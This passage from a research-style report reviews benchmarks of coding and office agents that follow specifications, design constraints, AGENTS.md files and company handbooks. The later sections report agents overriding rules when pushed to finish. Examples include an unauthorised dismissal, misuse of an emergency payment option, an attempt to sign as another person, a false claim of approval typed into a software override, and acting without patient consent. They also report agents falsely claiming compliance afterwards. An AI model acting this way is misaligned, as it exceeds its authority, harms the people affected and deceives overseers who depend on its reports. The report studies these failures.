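A few bad specifications could still affect many chains. If a random 1 percent of requests were impossible to satisfy from the text, about 18 percent of 20-request chains (1 − 0.99²⁰) would contain at least one. That is close to the 16 percent of chains that none of the ten agents completed on the first attempt. The audit missed some problems. After the agents had run, Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains because a hidden test depended on details of the developers' earlier code that the specifications did not require. The reviewers had also seen the tests, which may have made the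 specifications seem clearer than they were. Cuadron and Gupta have prepared a human review but have not yet reported its results.

Bad specifications cannot easily explain why agents did worse on faulty code, though. A missing rule should also cause problems on the developers' code, but the same agents, given the same specifications, failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often there.

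## Keeping to a project's design decisions

A patch (a change to a program's code) can do everything the request asks and pass every hidden test, and the project's developers may still reject it because it breaks a design constraint. A design constraint is a decision about how programmers must build the code. In the online shop, for example, the developers may have decided that every payment goes through one module, which enforces the limit of three attempts. An agent that adds a gift card page could write a new loop there that contacts the payment service directly and stops after three attempts. Tests that count the attempts would pass. But if the shop later lowers the limit to two in the payment module, the gift card page would still make three attempts.

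Projects record such decisions in several places. The purpose of the payment module may be in the documentation. A reviewer may have explained in a comment on an earlier change why a second loop is a bad idea. A context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md may include the rule as a direct instruction to coding agents. Often the only record is the surrounding code, where every page calls the same module. An agent can read that code, but it has to guess whether the pattern is deliberate.

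The developer's note *Respect the Spec* gives an example where the constraint was a name other programs relied on. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from 2025, was adding type information to a public function whose result contained a key called `pass`. Python reserves that word, so the notation the model had chosen did not work, and the model renamed the key to `pass_`. The types were then valid, but any program that looked up `pass` would fail.

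### One word in a Django patch

A clearer case comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, describe pull request 13410. (A pull request is a proposed change that other developers review before they accept it.) It repaired a function that locks a file so that two programs do not write to it at once. In simplified form, the accepted version is:

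```python
def lock(f, flags):
    try:
        fcntl.flock(f, flags)
        return True
    except BlockingIOError:
        return False
```

`BlockingIOError` means that another program already holds the lock. The coding agent's patch caught `OSError` instead, a much broader class that includes other errors, such as the one raised when a file system does not support locks. A function that catches every `OSError` can report such a failure as a lock held by another program, and the calling program may then wait for a lock that will never become free. Both versions give the same result in a test that locks the same file twice. Django's developers wanted the narrow version because the broad one would change how existing programs behave.

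Yu and colleagues' main example, also from Django, is less clear-cut. An early patch removed duplicate database results by calling `distinct()`. It passed all the tests, but developers reverted it after finding that it did not work properly with the PostgreSQL database. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one based on `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark. Supporting several databases is a design decision, but this failure is also an ordinary bug that a test on PostgreSQL could have caught.

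### Mining constraints from code reviews

Yu and colleagues collected such decisions in a benchmark called SWE-Shield. Their program DesignHunter goes through review discussions six comments at a time, and a language model extracts each design suggestion and its reason. DesignHunter then compares the code before and after the discussion to check whether the developers adopted the suggestion. Finally, it groups similar suggestions, and a model merges them into constraints. Each constraint states a problem, one or more solutions, the conditions under which each solution applies, and sample code. This produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked 374 of them and judged 90.4 percent of those valid.

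Constraints were then matched with issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Some constraints came from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue. Others came from elsewhere in the project's history and resembled something in the fix. Two annotators checked all 2,458 matches and rejected about a quarter. The remaining 1,787 constraints cover 495 issues in six repositories: Django, SymPy, Ansible, Teleport, Flipt and Open Library.

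Three language models each decide whether a constraint applies to a patch and, if so, whether the patch satisfies or violates it. The verdict is "satisfied" or "violated" if at least two models choose that label, and "neutral" otherwise. At least two models agreed in 95 percent of cases, but three models choosing among three labels at random would do so 78 percent of the time (1 − 6/27).

A comparison with people is more informative. Two developers checked the verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8 percent of them. Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.79. But with three labels, 80.8 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7 at most, so the 0.79 may describe agreement between the two developers. If about one verdict in five is open to dispute, the results for whole issues are uncertain too, because an issue has 3.6 constraints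 on average and a single false violation fails it.

### Passing tests and satisfying constraints

The table shows how many patches passed the tests, and how many of those also satisfied every constraint that applied to them.

| Agent and model | Source of issues | Passed the tests | Share of passing patches that satisfied all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 36% |
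| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 41% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 77% | 45% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 13% | 35% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | SWE-bench Pro | 18% | 41% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | SWE-bench Pro | 30% | 45% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 43% | 53% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that fewer than half of the resolved issues satisfied every constraint, which is true for six of the seven agents. Between 36 and 43 percent of all patches violated at least one constraint. Another 13 to 24 percent were neutral, meaning that none of the constraints applied, so a patch that didn't satisfy every constraint didn't necessarily violate one.

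Patches that passed the tests were hardly more likely than failing ones to respect the design. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, 53 percent of passing patches and 48 percent of failing ones satisfied all the constraints. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.12, and no agent's result was statistically significant. Errors by the judges would weaken any measured association. Yu and colleagues also left out pure descriptions of functional bugs, which are what tests usually catch, so a strong association would have been surprising. Still, passing the tests is very weak evidence that a patch respects these constraints.

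Most of these violations are poor evidence that agents fail to apply rules they understand. Some constraints came from the review of the change that fixed the issue, and the agent could not have seen that review. In some cases, nobody may have stated the decision before the review.

The pattern of violations also fits agents that did not know which design the project preferred. On SWE-bench Pro, the four models together violated 377 different constraints, but only 35 of these, or 9 percent, were violated by all four. If each model had picked at random between two plausible designs, all four would have picked the wrong one in about 7 percent of the cases where at least one did. Yu and colleagues describe the 35 as a shared core that current models consistently miss, but that number is not much higher than chance would produce.

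A comparison with human programmers would help too. Yu and colleagues noticed that some patches approved by the projects' own developers broke relevant constraints, but do not report how many.

### Giving the agent the constraint

Yu and colleagues also gave agents the constraints for each issue and told them to revise their first patches. This experiment bears most directly on whether agents apply rules they understand, because the agents now had the rules in front of them. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9 to 35.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it stayed above 30 percent for every agent. This suggests that many of the violations had causes other than not knowing the constraints.

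In one example, the constraint required the agent to reuse existing minimum and maximum functions when they were available. The agent recognised this requirement, but its revised patch did not try those functions first, so the program still ran the agent's own version in some cases. This resembles the "explained only" outcome.

However, nobody asked the agents what the constraints meant, so some may have misread them. Some of the remaining violations are probably errors by the judges. The agents were also revising patches they had already written, and might have done better if they had seen the constraints from the start. After revising, every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests.

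### What projects tell their agents

Developers usually give an agent a project's decisions in a context file before it starts. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) searched 22,854 popular, active repositories for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md in October 2026, and found at least one of the two in 26.3 percent of them and in 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. The median set of instructions had 818 words, and 98 percent of the sets contained at least one rule. About 74 percent had rules on code conventions and quality, and 73 percent had rules on building and delivering the software. These shares by subject are rough, because language models sorted the rules and agreed with a human reviewer only about half the time.

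Zarzycki also found that 74 percent of the directives gave no reason, which could be a problem for design decisions in particular. An agent cannot tell from "Send every payment through the payment module" alone whether refunds count. If the file also gives the reason, that the module enforces the limit on charges, the agent can work out that a refund probably does not need to go through the module.

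*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents follow these files in practice, using 6,541 commits (saved changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 public repositories. A language model extracted instructions from the context files in force at the time and kept those that a reader could check in the changed files. It excluded "Run the linter", for example, because running a style checker leaves no trace there. Another model wrote a script to check each instruction, and 2,053 instructions had both an accepted script and at least one relevant commit.

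On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8 percent of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near that average. Agents always followed 54.4 percent of the instructions and never followed 37.3 percent. Average compliance was 38.2 percent for the 40 instructions about architecture, the category closest to design constraints, but the difference from other categories was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

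The split between "always" and "never" is partly a product of the method. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, which leaves little room for intermediate results, although the split was nearly as sharp among instructions with at least five. A manual check also found that only 71 percent of 94 scripts implemented their instruction correctly. The most common error was to treat an example as a requirement. If a file illustrated a naming rule with `PaymentService`, a script might require that exact name and fail almost every commit. Other scripts reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check.

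Even a correct script cannot show whether an agent did something because of an instruction or would have done it without one. Some of the instructions that agents always followed probably described what they do anyway.

### A rule that no agent follows by accident

Two experiments avoided this problem by asking for a meaningless marker. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to about 63 percent of its functions on the main test project.

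McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, put the instruction in five positions, spread the project's guidance over up to four files, and added a second file that contradicted the instruction. None of these changes had a detectable effect. Compliance was 64.1 percent with the contradiction and 63.7 percent without it. Within the range tested, the evidence is fairly strong that length and contradiction hardly matter. Position and the number of files could still have an effect of up to about six percentage points.

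The task made a much bigger difference. Compliance was 84 percent when the agent built a button and 45 percent when it reorganised a sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6 percent with each additional function in a session. However, this pattern varied between tasks, and McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis.

These omissions are unusually good evidence of a failure to apply a rule, because the instruction is too simple to misread and a comment takes no skill to write. In the sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, about a tenth of the total, 28 percent of the functions still lacked the comment, compared with 37 percent in the other sessions.

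*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar marker in Python to test four wordings of one rule on 86 tasks. Each cell shows the percentage of sessions in which every function had the marker.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the marker to every function you add or modify | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
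| The same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| If you add or modify a function, add the marker | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Never add or modify a function without the marker | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

All four sentences require the same thing, yet Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 17 to 72 percent. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook the conditional version more easily because they must first judge whether the condition applies. But the direct version also covers only functions that the agent adds or modifies, so agents must make the same judgment there. The experiment used only one sentence for each style, so the difference may come from the particular sentences rather than their styles.

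Adding a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Sonnet 5 and made no clear difference to Opus 5. This doesn't settle whether projects should explain their design decisions, because an agent can apply the marker rule mechanically but may need the reason behind a design decision to recognise the cases the decision covers.

### Why the compliance rates differ

Opus 5's 78 percent isn't directly comparable to the 63 percent in McMillan's experiment, because McMillan counted individual functions, while Tsuchida and colleagues counted a session as compliant only if every function had the marker. McMillan's figures imply that at most 16 of the 690 sessions on the three longer tasks, which averaged 15 to 17.5 functions each, would have met that standard. Tsuchida and colleagues' tasks probably involved far fewer functions per session, and Opus 5 is also a newer model.

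The large effect of wording is compatible with McMillan's finding that the layout of the file hardly matters, because Tsuchida and colleagues changed the instruction itself, while McMillan changed what surrounded it.

Agents in McMillan's sessions complied only partially, which is harder to reconcile with the instructions that agents in public repositories either always or never followed. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of rules. Real instructions range from things an agent does anyway to things it would never do, while no agent writes the marker by habit. Voria and colleagues' scripts also gave one verdict per commit, and half of the commits changed a single file, so the scripts were less likely to detect an agent that followed a rule in one function but not in the next.

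### Choices that become expensive later

An agent that starts a program from scratch makes its own design decisions and has to work with them later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and extends the code it wrote before, without access to the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's required external behavior.

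One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python's rules throughout the program at the first stage passes that stage's tests, but has to rewrite much of the program at the second and fifth. A programmer could reasonably make the same choice, since the first specification doesn't mention other languages.

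None of the 15 models passed every test for any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8 percent of stages. A mistake the agent never repairs counts against every later stage, which partly explains the low figure. Judged only on the tests new to each stage, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in its most complicated functions, those with more than ten independent paths. The number of paths is roughly one more than the number of branches. A function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which has a complexity of 20 × 10 = 200, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, which each have a complexity of 4 × 5 =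 20. The large function has half of the total complexity of 400, so the erosion is 0.5.

Erosion rose during 77 percent of the agents' attempts. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages by adding nearly identical branches for each new option. Erosion averaged 0.68 across agents and 0.34 across 473 open-source Python projects, where it rose in 53 percent of cases. These averages are more useful than the finding that agents' code erodes five times faster per step, because an agent's step is a stage that adds a whole feature, while a project's step is a commit that may change a few lines.

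Instructions to avoid bloated code lowered initial erosion, but it usually kept rising, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the stages. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. If complicated functions were the main reason agents failed later stages, cleaner code should have raised the share of stages passed. Unlike Cuadron and Gupta in their chains of requests, Orlanski and colleagues did not give agents the same request on well-designed code. It is therefore unclear how many of the later failures came from poor early design and how many from harder specifications.

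## Following many rules through a long task

Suppose the online shop gives an agent a 40-page refund policy and asks it to answer the day's emails. One sentence in the policy requires a manager's written approval for any refund over $200, and the agent refunds a customer $300 without that approval.

The agent may have broken the rule without realizing it. Perhaps it never opened that page, or it read the rule early on and did not apply it an hour later, or it mistook another employee for the manager. Or the agent may have broken the rule knowingly, because it noticed that the approval was missing, could not reach the manager, and paid anyway to finish its task of answering every email. The shop loses $300 either way, but a shorter policy might prevent the first failure and would probably do little about the second.

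### Small error rates and many rules

Errors compound over rules just as they do over steps. If an agent gets each rule right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it satisfies all *n* rules of a task with probability *p*ⁿ. For a task with 20 rules, an agent that gets each rule right 98 percent of the time satisfies all of them only about 67 percent of the time.

| Chance of getting each rule right | All of 5 rules | All of 20 rules | All of 50 rules |
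|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To satisfy all 20 rules in 95 percent of tasks, the agent would have to follow each rule 99.7 percent of the time, missing it about once in 390 tasks.

The formula relies on two assumptions that don't hold exactly. It treats a rule as equally easy to follow alone or among 50 others, and it treats mistakes on different rules as independent.

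### Company handbooks

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) built 65 office tasks around company handbooks. Each task is set in one of ten fictional companies, where the agent can use files, email, chat and other tools. The agent gets a short request, such as to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. It has to find and open the handbook, which is 20 to 124 pages long.

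Experts in fields such as insurance and medical billing wrote ten handbooks. For each task, the builders then changed details that affect the outcome, such as who may approve a dismissal or how long a lab result remains valid. As in ICLWorld, an agent that relies on memory instead of the handbook it was given will get some rules wrong.

Programs check the final state of the files, messages and calendars against 824 criteria, an average of 12.7 per task. About 72 percent of the criteria cover things the agent should have done, and the rest cover things it should not have done. In one task, the agent has to add three interviews to a calendar with 283 events, and the final calendar must contain exactly 286. A run earns a strict pass only if it meets every criterion.

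Panavas and colleagues ran each task four times with 20 models, some of them at several reasoning settings. On the July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 had the highest strict pass rate, 36.2 percent. If all criteria were equally hard and independent, a model with that rate would meet each criterion about 92 percent of the time, since 0.923 to the power of 12.7, the average number of criteria per task, is about 0.362.

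Newer models do better. Surge AI, which built the benchmark, lists more recent scores on its page *DAYJOB*. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3 percent per task, or about 95 percent per criterion. A gain of about three points per criterion thus corresponds to 16 points per task.

### Do misses come one at a time?

Panavas and colleagues also report how often runs would pass if they could miss one criterion, which lets us test the assumption that misses are independent. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting had a strict pass rate of 21.9 percent, or about 89 percent per criterion. If its misses were independent, it would miss exactly one criterion in another 35 percent of runs, so allowing one miss would raise its score to 57 percent, but the score rose only to about 46 percent. GPT-5.5 had almost the same strict pass rate but reached only about 32 percent. The paper's statement that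 scores roughly double when one miss is allowed therefore fits Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.5.

These results suggest that misses cluster, and one failure shows how this can happen. A pharmacy's handbook forbade the agent to send an insurer any lab result more than six months old. The result in the patient's folder was one day too old, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file. This one mistake made the agent fail several criteria, because it emailed the insurer, did not record a hold and did not alert its colleagues.

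The 92 percent figure for Claude Fable 5 is probably too high because failures cluster. A few runs that fail many criteria lower the average pass rate per criterion without changing the number of perfect runs. There are also more criteria than decisions behind them. If a typical task depended on four separate decisions (an invented number), a strict pass rate of 36.2 percent would mean the agent got each decision right only 78 percent of the time.

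An agent can also lose track of a detail it has already looked up. In a finance task, the handbook required a manager's approval for any item over $5,000, and an analyst had posted an approval for his own $7,500 expense. Opus 4.8 flagged the expense, found the approval message and looked up five users to see who wrote it. It then confused the analyst with the company's finance controller and cleared the expense.

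Surge AI's own post about the benchmark gives this case as an example of both ignoring the result of a check and losing details during a long task. The second description fits better, because the agent's reasoning shows that it was still trying to apply the rule but had wrongly concluded that the controller approved the expense.

### Many rules in a single reply

Office tasks are hard for many reasons besides the number of rules. Vasileva (2026) varied only that number in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. She asked 15 models for short texts that had to satisfy between 1 and 12 constraints, such as having exactly three paragraphs or avoiding the letter "e". Programs checked every constraint.

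On average, models satisfied about 72 percent of constraints given alone and 41 percent of constraints given in groups of eight, so *p* falls as *n* grows. The drop was about twice as large for constraints on a text's structure, such as the number of sentences, as for constraints on particular words or letters. Models usually avoided a forbidden word even when given many other constraints.

Models satisfied all eight constraints in 5.7 percent of texts. If each constraint had an independent 41 percent chance of being satisfied, they would have done so in less than 0.1 percent. Vasileva nonetheless describes the failures as nearly independent, because the average correlation between two constraints was only 0.07.

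The difference probably arises because the 41 percent is an average over very different models and constraints. Suppose one model satisfies 80 percent of constraints and another satisfies none. Their average is 40 percent, from which the formula predicts that 0.07 percent of texts will satisfy all eight constraints. But the first model satisfies all eight in 17 percent of its texts, so the true average is about 8 percent. The formula therefore works best for a single model on rules of similar difficulty.

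The strongest model, GPT-5.5, satisfied all the constraints at least half the time until there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three constraints or fewer. Telling models to plan first did not help, and asking them to review their text helped only a little.

When a model had five attempts and any success counted, it could handle one or two more constraints. The largest improvement was between 22 and 24 percentage points, although independent attempts should have produced improvements of more than 50 points. The models apparently tended to fail repeatedly on the same texts.

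These constraints are only a rough substitute for a handbook because they all apply to the same few sentences, while a handbook's rules mostly apply at different times. Some scores also reflect formatting. The checking program reads the part of a reply that the model marks as its answer, or the whole reply if no part is marked. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked an answer in only 47 percent of its replies.

### Finding a rule and calculating with it

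An agent can fail to use a rule or use it incorrectly. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) measured these errors separately in *RULEARENA*, with 816 problems about airline baggage fees, income tax and trades between basketball teams. The models received all the rules for the subject, up to about 20,000 tokens. The table shows results for the hardest baggage and tax problems, with one solved example in the prompt.

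| Problems and model | Necessary rules used | Used rules applied correctly | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 97% | 11% |
| Baggage, o1-preview | 93% | 96% | 46% |
| Tax, GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 0% |
| Tax, o1-preview | 94% | 89% | 24% |

On the baggage problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied rules as accurately as o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but it used fewer of the necessary rules and got about a quarter as many answers right. Zhou and colleagues found that, across their results, answer accuracy correlated most strongly with the share of necessary rules a model used.

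Most of the rules that models missed apply only in certain cases. For example, when a bag is both too heavy and too large, the airline charges only the higher of the two fees. One model added a $200 fee for weight to a $30 fee for size instead of charging $200. The gift card exception in a refund policy is similar, because most refunds don't involve it.

Calculation errors were most common in rules that combine several earlier results. Models gave considerably better answers when they wrote and ran a program for the calculation, but they still made many mistakes.

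These models are from 2024, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The measure of which rules a model used also depended on how GPT-4o interpreted the model's answer. The measure cannot distinguish a rule the model overlooked from one it considered and wrongly rejected.

### When an agent has the rule and breaks it

In one of the HANDBOOK.md tasks, the agent was allowed to dismiss an employee only with written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice president who was not one of the two emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one run, it searched for the authorisation, found none, and still cut off the employee's access and announced the departure.

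*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents override a rule in this way, which Panavas and colleagues do not count. It uses 97 office scenarios in which the agent cannot finish the task without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and nobody who could sign is available. The best an agent can do is complete the permitted part of the work and report that it could not do the rest.

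Each scenario has three versions. In one, the rule is in an internal document that the task tells the agent to consult. In another, the rule is in the user's request. The third has no such rule and the action is permitted, which shows whether an agent is simply reluctant to act.

Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models in 13,968 runs, with and without pressure to finish. In the runs with pressure, the agent had instructions to keep working until the task was complete. Whenever it stopped early, an automatic message sent it back to work, up to six times. The message stated that it did not come from the user. A program recorded a violation if the agent changed the item the rule protected.

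| | Violations, rule in a document | Violations, rule stated by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Without pressure | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| With pressure | 43.6% | 8.5% |

The models differed widely in how often they broke the rule. When they were under pressure and the rule was in a document, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 percent. No model was close to the average of 43.6 percent, since six broke the rule in at least 72 percent of runs and the other six in less than 15 percent. Anyone who wants to use an agent for such work therefore needs the figure for that particular model.

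In one run with pressure, Gemma 4 12B had to pay a research grant that lacked a second signature. The payment tool had an emergency option, which the procedure allowed only for payments that a bank had returned. The model first tried to sign as someone else, but the tool refused, so it stopped and reported the problem. After the second automatic message, it wrote down what the emergency option was for and used it anyway. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the model did not pay even after six messages.

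### How deliberate were the violations?

Lee and colleagues recorded 1,016 violations of document rules under pressure. In 98.3 percent of them, a tool had displayed the rule before the agent first used the company's work software. They also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read a sample of 98 of these runs, and in 89 percent the agent had written the rule down before acting. These notes are some evidence that the agents understood the rule, although nobody asked them what it meant.

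The sample includes only violations where the same model had kept the rule on the same task without pressure, so it does not represent all the violations. There were 316 such cases among the document rules. In the other 700 violations, the model had also broken the rule without pressure, and the judge read none of those. In another 49 pairs of runs, the model broke the rule only without pressure, so chance may also account for some of the 316.

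More than a third of the 178 violations in the wider sample, which also covered rules stated by users, look more like accidents. In 37, the agent ran the forbidden command as a test or by mistake. In another 29, it misidentified the protected item or changed it along with many others in one command.

The agents' stated reasons are mixed too, and an agent could give more than one for the same violation. In 83 percent of the violations, the agent cited the user's goal, which suggests it put the task ahead of the rule. But in 30 percent it claimed an exception applied, and in 20 percent it assumed the software would block anything improper. An agent that relies on a nonexistent safeguard has made a factual mistake, even if it is also trying to finish the task.

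Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so their results cannot show how often the most capable agents do this. But the problem also occurs in at least one proprietary model, GPT-5.5, which carried out the unauthorised dismissal.

### Reading a consent rule and acting without consent

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents in 47 simulations built from real cases in which an advocate had helped a patient obtain care. The agent has to contact insurers, clinics and suppliers, and it needs the patient's permission before it shares records or arranges care. A separate program confirmed that the agent can reach the goal in every simulation without breaking a rule.

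Agents using 14 models reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. They broke a rule in 254 of those 921 runs (28 percent), most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6 percent of its runs, more than any other model, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5 percent.

Agents could open a short guide on when to get consent, and did so in 76 percent of runs. They still acted without permission in 29 percent of the runs where they had read the guide, compared with 39 percent of the runs where they hadn't. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that agents often know the rule but don't apply it. The comparison is only a rough measure of how much the guide helps, because agents chose whether to open it and may have been more careful in other ways when they did.

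Pressure to finish does not explain these failures well. Runs in which the agent broke a rule were longer than runs in which it did not, even for the same model on the same case. Agents also often broke a rule early, with the first violation at a median of 42 percent of the way through the run.

A better explanation is that agents failed to notice which actions the rule covered. In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked for his permission, and he allowed it to contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his personal details, and cited his consent, which did not cover the clinic.

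An experiment with two models supports this explanation. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave the models a safe route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could ask for permission when the route included that step. But the route also told them whom to contact and in what order, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the consent steps alone.

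Across seven of the hardest cases, agents reached every outcome 52 times, but each time they broke a rule, nearly always the same one within each case. The models may share a blind spot, or the simulation may not make those rules clear enough. Vasudevan and colleagues did not test human advocates, whose results would help settle the question.

### What agents report afterwards

An agent that breaks a rule often doesn't disclose it in its final report. In nearly every failed run that Panavas and colleagues read, the agent ended by claiming that it had followed the handbook. The agent that sent the outdated lab result claimed to have followed the procedure strictly.

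In 60 of the 178 violations in Lee and colleagues' sample, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. In 67, it admitted the violation, often with a justification. In nearly all the rest, it described what it had done without mentioning that this broke a rule. The models that broke rules most often were less likely to admit it.

### Ability or priority?

When an agent writes down a rule and then breaks it, it may be unable to apply the rule in that situation, or it may be giving another instruction priority. One way to find out which is to remove the reason to break the rule and leave the rule unchanged. If the agent then complies, it was probably able to apply the rule all along.

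By this test, much of the behaviour in Unfinished-Bench reflects what the models prioritise. Pressure to finish does not change a rule or make it harder to read, yet it raised the average violation rate for document rules by 11 points. In half of the cases where a model broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before receiving any automatic message, so the instruction to keep going was enough to cause the violation.

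The differences between models support the same conclusion. Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B are similar in size, and both took the action in 93.8 percent of runs when it was permitted. When a document forbade it and they were under pressure, Gemma broke the rule in 80.9 percent of runs and Qwen in 6.7 percent. Qwen's lower rate evidently does not just reflect a reluctance to act, and it shows that a model of this size can recognise when to stop.

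The large gap between rules in documents and rules from users is harder to interpret. It may show that models give more weight to what the user says. But some of it may come from an extra step, because the user also tells the agent which items the rule covers, while an agent that has only the document must work this out from the company's software. In very long runs, a summary also replaces earlier parts of the conversation but the user's first message stays, so a rule from a document is easier to lose. This probably had little effect on the main result, because the gap was already 27 points in the shorter runs without pressure.

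The user in these scenarios had no authority to lift the rule, so the agent had no good reason to treat a request for a payment as permission to break it. But putting a request ahead of a rule is not always disobedience. An agent that has learned to be helpful might make the payment because a user who asks for it without mentioning the rule may seem to want it almost regardless of the consequences.

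### Why the remedies differ

An agent that loses track of rules needs help finding and applying them at the right moment. A developer can split a long task into parts and supply only the rules for each part, or turn the rules into a sequence of steps, as Vasudevan and colleagues did with their safe routes. A program can do the calculations. Removing rules that make no difference may also help, since under the *p*ⁿ formula each one is another chance to fail a strict test, and it may make the others harder to follow.

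More reasoning may also help with rules that models lose track of. When Vasudevan and colleagues lowered the reasoning setting of Muse Spark 1.2, the share of runs that reached every outcome fell by 8.5 percentage points, but the share that did so without breaking a rule fell by 27. Panavas and colleagues found much smaller effects. Higher settings changed scores by −2.7 to +3 points, which could easily be chance with 260 runs per setting.

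Another reminder of the rule will probably help less with an agent that overrides rules, because most of the agents in the judged sample had just written the rule down. Changing the instructions that compete with the rule would make more sense. The developer can drop the demand to finish no matter what, state that an incomplete task is acceptable, and give the agent someone to ask. Choosing a different model may help even more, given the differences between models that Lee and colleagues found.

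Developers could also move the most important rules from the document into the user's request. Violations under pressure were about five times as common when the rule was in a document as when it was in the request. But Lee and colleagues put only one rule in the request. If a developer moved all 40 pages there, the request would be very long, and the agent might start to lose track of rules again.

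Fixing one kind of failure can also make another worse. In BABA-Bench, 71 percent of incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped before finishing the required work. Telling agents to keep going might reduce these failures, but similar instructions increased violations in Unfinished-Bench.

Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules outside the model, with software that checks an action before it happens. In the online shop, the payment module could block any refund over $200 that a manager hasn't approved. This would work whether the agent had lost the rule or overridden it, but only for rules that a program can check.

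The software also has to verify the approval itself. In Unfinished-Bench, Muse Glimmer 30B had to submit a regulatory return that lacked the finance chief's signature. The software had an override option that prompted for a reason. The agent falsely wrote that the finance chief had approved the return by email, and the software accepted it.

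## Checking code against the specification

Most requirements have no software to enforce them, so somebody has to notice when the code breaks one. Coding agents often check the code themselves, either by writing tests or by rereading it next to the specification. Both tasks require the agent to apply the specification again. To test a limit of three payment attempts, for example, the agent has to work out which situation would show whether the code allows a fourth, and what a correct program would do in that situation.

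### Planting errors to test the tests

A tester can find out whether a test suite works by planting errors in a correct program and counting how many the suite detects. Testers call each altered copy a mutant, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

The three tests for the payment function described earlier cover immediate success, success after a failure, and an outage. Suppose the specification requires the program to make at most three attempts, to try again after a dropped connection, and to return False if the payment never goes through. The tester makes three mutants, each breaking one requirement. The tests detect the mutant that gives up after one failure and the mutant that returns True during an outage. They miss the mutant that makes a fourth attempt because no test counts the requests. The mutation score is therefore two out of three.

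A test that always fails would detect every mutant. Testers therefore also run the suite on a correct program and discard any test that fails there. The share of tests that pass on the correct program is the suite's validity.

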